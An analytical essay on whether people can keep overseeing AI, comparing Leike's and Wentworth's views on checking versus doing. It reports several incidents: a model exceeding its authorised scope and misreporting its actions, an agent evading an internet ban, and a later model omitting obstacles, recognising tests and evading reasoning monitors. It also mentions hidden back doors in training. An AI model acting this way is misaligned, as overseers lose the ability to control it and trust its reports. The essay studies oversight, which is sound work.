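Leike's 2022 essay gives the main case for expecting people to remain able to evaluate AI outputs. He argues that evaluation is easier than generation in many fields. Football spectators can see who is winning without being able to play, and buyers can compare smartphones they couldn't build. Employers can judge their staff's work in a fraction of the time it takes to do. If they couldn't judge it, he says, promotions and dismissals would be close to random, and firms that skipped them would do better.

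For research, Leike cites the NeurIPS experiment, in which two committees judged the same papers. A paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and 12 hours to review, with four reviews of three hours each. Yet the committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, and 94% of the time on papers rated good enough for a talk or special mention. Leike considers this level of agreement remarkably high for so little effort.

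Since each committee would have rejected about half the papers the other accepted, 77% agreement implies that each accepted about 23%. Two committees that accepted 23% of papers at random would agree about 65% of the time, so the reviews contained real information, but less than the 77% suggests. Agreement also doesn't show that the papers were right, and Leike claims only that evaluation is easier for the task of getting a paper into NeurIPS.

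He also makes an argument that doesn't depend on these examples. If alignment research were no easier to judge than to do, a person who solved the problem without AI could not convince others, and every developer would have to solve it again. Anyone who expects human researchers to make progress together therefore already assumes they can recognise good work.

Leike himself lists exceptions. Nutritional supplements often don't contain what the label promises, and buyers can't tell without a laboratory. A malicious AI could hide a back door in a model by controlling the randomness used in training, and a reviewer who had never heard of this trick would miss it. If reviewers can't run a piece of code because it might be dangerous, rewriting it could be easier than finding a flaw in it.

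John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thinks the supplements are the normal case. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he says that if he thoroughly researched his keyboard, flip-flops or refrigerator, he would usually find a flaw he hadn't noticed and would gladly have paid to fix. Manufacturers have no reason to fix such flaws because buyers don't know what to look for. He expects the same problem when people hand alignment research to AI, because they don't fully understand what they want.

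Wentworth presents this as his best guess at where he and Christiano differ. He attributes to Christiano the view that checking is generally easy, and gives that view almost no chance of being right. The view is compatible with Christiano's 2019 story, since a person can believe that most delegated work is easy enough to check and still fear what happens to goals that are hard to measure. Wentworth still sees a real chance that people will successfully hand most alignment research to AI.

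One commenter replied that when he learns more about a popular product, he mostly discovers clever features he hadn't known about. A buyer also doesn't need the best possible refrigerator, only one worth its price. This answer is fair for refrigerators but weaker for research that will shape the next AI system, where one overlooked flaw could outweigh all the work's good features.

Another commenter divided hard-to-check work into two kinds. If the reviewer knows she can't follow the work, she can reject it or ask for an explanation. The dangerous kind is work she wrongly thinks she understands. He thought a good reviewer would rarely make that mistake. The freelancers often did, but they were not specialists.

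The cases give each side some support. The automated researchers' methods were much quicker to check than to invent, as Leike would expect. But the freelancers with a list of research questions and the AI reviewer of the two agent-written papers both struggled to tell which points mattered, and that fits Wentworth's complaint.

A critic that points out flaws can answer much of that complaint, but not if people are unsure what they would want on reflection. A commenter on Wentworth's essay says that even a mathematical proof that one refrigerator best served his long-term values wouldn't help him, because he couldn't check whether its assumptions about those values were right.

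The comparison between checking and doing also leaves out the checker's ability. Judging a proof may be much easier than finding it and still be too hard for the person reviewing it. Leike argues that people with AI help have an advantage over a *similarly* capable AI, so his argument requires helpers that keep pace with the system they check. He needs this to last only until AI can do alignment research about as well as people, and then wants to hand the harder problem to that AI.

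By January 2026 Leike was more optimistic than ever about this plan, but he wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that Anthropic had spent much of 2025 on vague, difficult tasks without making much progress. Once people no longer understand what models do, he expects developers will have to raise a score on a test they can't look at and don't fully trust. He thinks a human-level automated researcher would avoid this problem because its work would fall within his team's expertise. A reader objected that many copies of one model would all make the same subtle mistakes, whereas human science relies on different groups making different mistakes.

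### Judging conduct instead of quality

A manager who can't read Japanese can't tell whether a translation is good, but he may still discover that his translator sent the contract to a rival firm, and he can tell that the translator had no permission to send it. Similarly, people might be able to check an AI's conduct after they can no longer judge its work. They would ask whether it stayed within its instructions, left other people's systems alone and reported honestly on what it had done.

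OpenAI used this kind of evidence in September 2026, when it shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model went beyond its permitted tasks without checking back, and sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of its actions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation".

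Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the new model was also more capable than the previous one at complex tasks and less likely to give up before finishing. Jain described a trade-off between an agent that pushes through obstacles and one that stays within its limits. Evaluators who looked only at finished work might well have preferred the new model, so checking its conduct added information that they could not have gotten from its results alone.

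OpenAI can also compare conduct between models. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the previous model had scored better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Developers can act on a change in such a score even if they can't judge everything the models produce.

Another incident that month worked in a similar way. An agent in training was supposed to have no internet access, but got round the restriction and reached a public chatbot. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that monitoring alerted OpenAI after 15 minutes and that the company stopped the run about two and a half hours later. Nobody had to know whether the agent's work was any good. (This was a different model, not GPT-6.1 Astra.)

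The decision to shelve the model doesn't show that OpenAI could judge the model's work on a difficult proof or a large program. The testers knew what they had authorised, so they could check the model's conduct against that, but they may have no comparable standard for its results. The reports give no rate of violations and no estimate of how many the tests missed. Withholding the model also didn't repair it, and according to Digital Trends, OpenAI still had to investigate what had made it worse.

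OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's safety report, according to which the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. This suggests that OpenAI had undone much of the damage, although the quoted comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, not the model it had shelved. However, GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting its work, showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

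A model that behaves well because it recognises a test will look better than it is. thezvi concludes that developers are losing ground if scores stay the same, because the tests become more misleading as the challenge grows. That may be too strong, since awareness of a test doesn't always change behaviour. Leike reports in *Alignment is not solved* that removing one set of training data made Claude Opus 4.5 much less aware of tests, and that the final model also behaved better. He thinks test awareness accounts for only a small part of the improvement in Anthropic's models during 2025.

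Leike's evidence comes from automated audits, in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges what happened. He says one serious type of misbehaviour by agents has been close to zero in these audits since Claude Sonnet 4.5, after fairly simple changes to training. He calls the audits very imperfect, and trusting their results means trusting the model that judges them. But they show that developers can correct misbehaviour they know how to describe.

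In his 2024 talk, Leike argued that this could protect people against deliberate deception as well. If misconduct is easier to detect than to commit, a monitor that uses all its abilities should catch an agent of similar size. Leike acknowledged that an agent could behave well nearly all the time and wait for a rare opportunity, but it would have to spend some effort on every task deciding whether it had arrived. The argument depends on getting the monitor to use everything it knows, which is one of the problems weak-to-strong training is meant to solve.

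Conduct and quality also overlap. Suppose someone asks an agent to fix a payment error and it changes a library that twenty other programs use. Whether it exceeded its instructions depends on whether the repair required that change, and a person who doesn't understand the code can't tell. A back door hidden in the randomness of a training program would be serious misconduct, but a reviewer would see only ordinary code. Conduct is easiest to judge when the rule is simple, such as a ban on internet access, but some important rules are more complicated.

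### From easy tasks to hard ones

People could also supervise AI on the tasks they can judge and rely on what it learns there carrying over to the tasks they can't. A child who learns not to lie about broken plates may also tell the truth about things her parents can't check. Leike described the extreme version as giving a model ordinary human feedback and hoping for the best. He was sceptical of it but wanted researchers to test it.

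The weak-to-strong experiments are discouraging because their worst results were on predicting which answers people prefer. Leike took this as some evidence that ordinary RLHF won't scale to models that surpass their evaluators, though he called this reasoning by analogy, because people are not small language models. Later tests of training on easy tasks found no reliable method either. The automated researchers did much better with weak supervisors, but they used a score that can't be calculated without the correct answers.

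A more gradual version might make each step easier. A commenter on *alignment remains a hard unsolved problem* argues that AI progress has been smooth and that developers already have fairly capable, very well aligned models. On this view, those models can monitor the next generation, which will be only somewhat more capable. If this works, people never have to directly supervise a model far more capable than they are.

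But each handover has to work. If every generation had a 95% chance of passing on the intended behaviour, ten handovers would all succeed about 60% of the time. The true chances are unknown, and people could repair some failures by testing each generation on tasks they can still judge. Those tests would catch a model that had become dishonest in general, but not one that was unreliable only on tasks people couldn't check.
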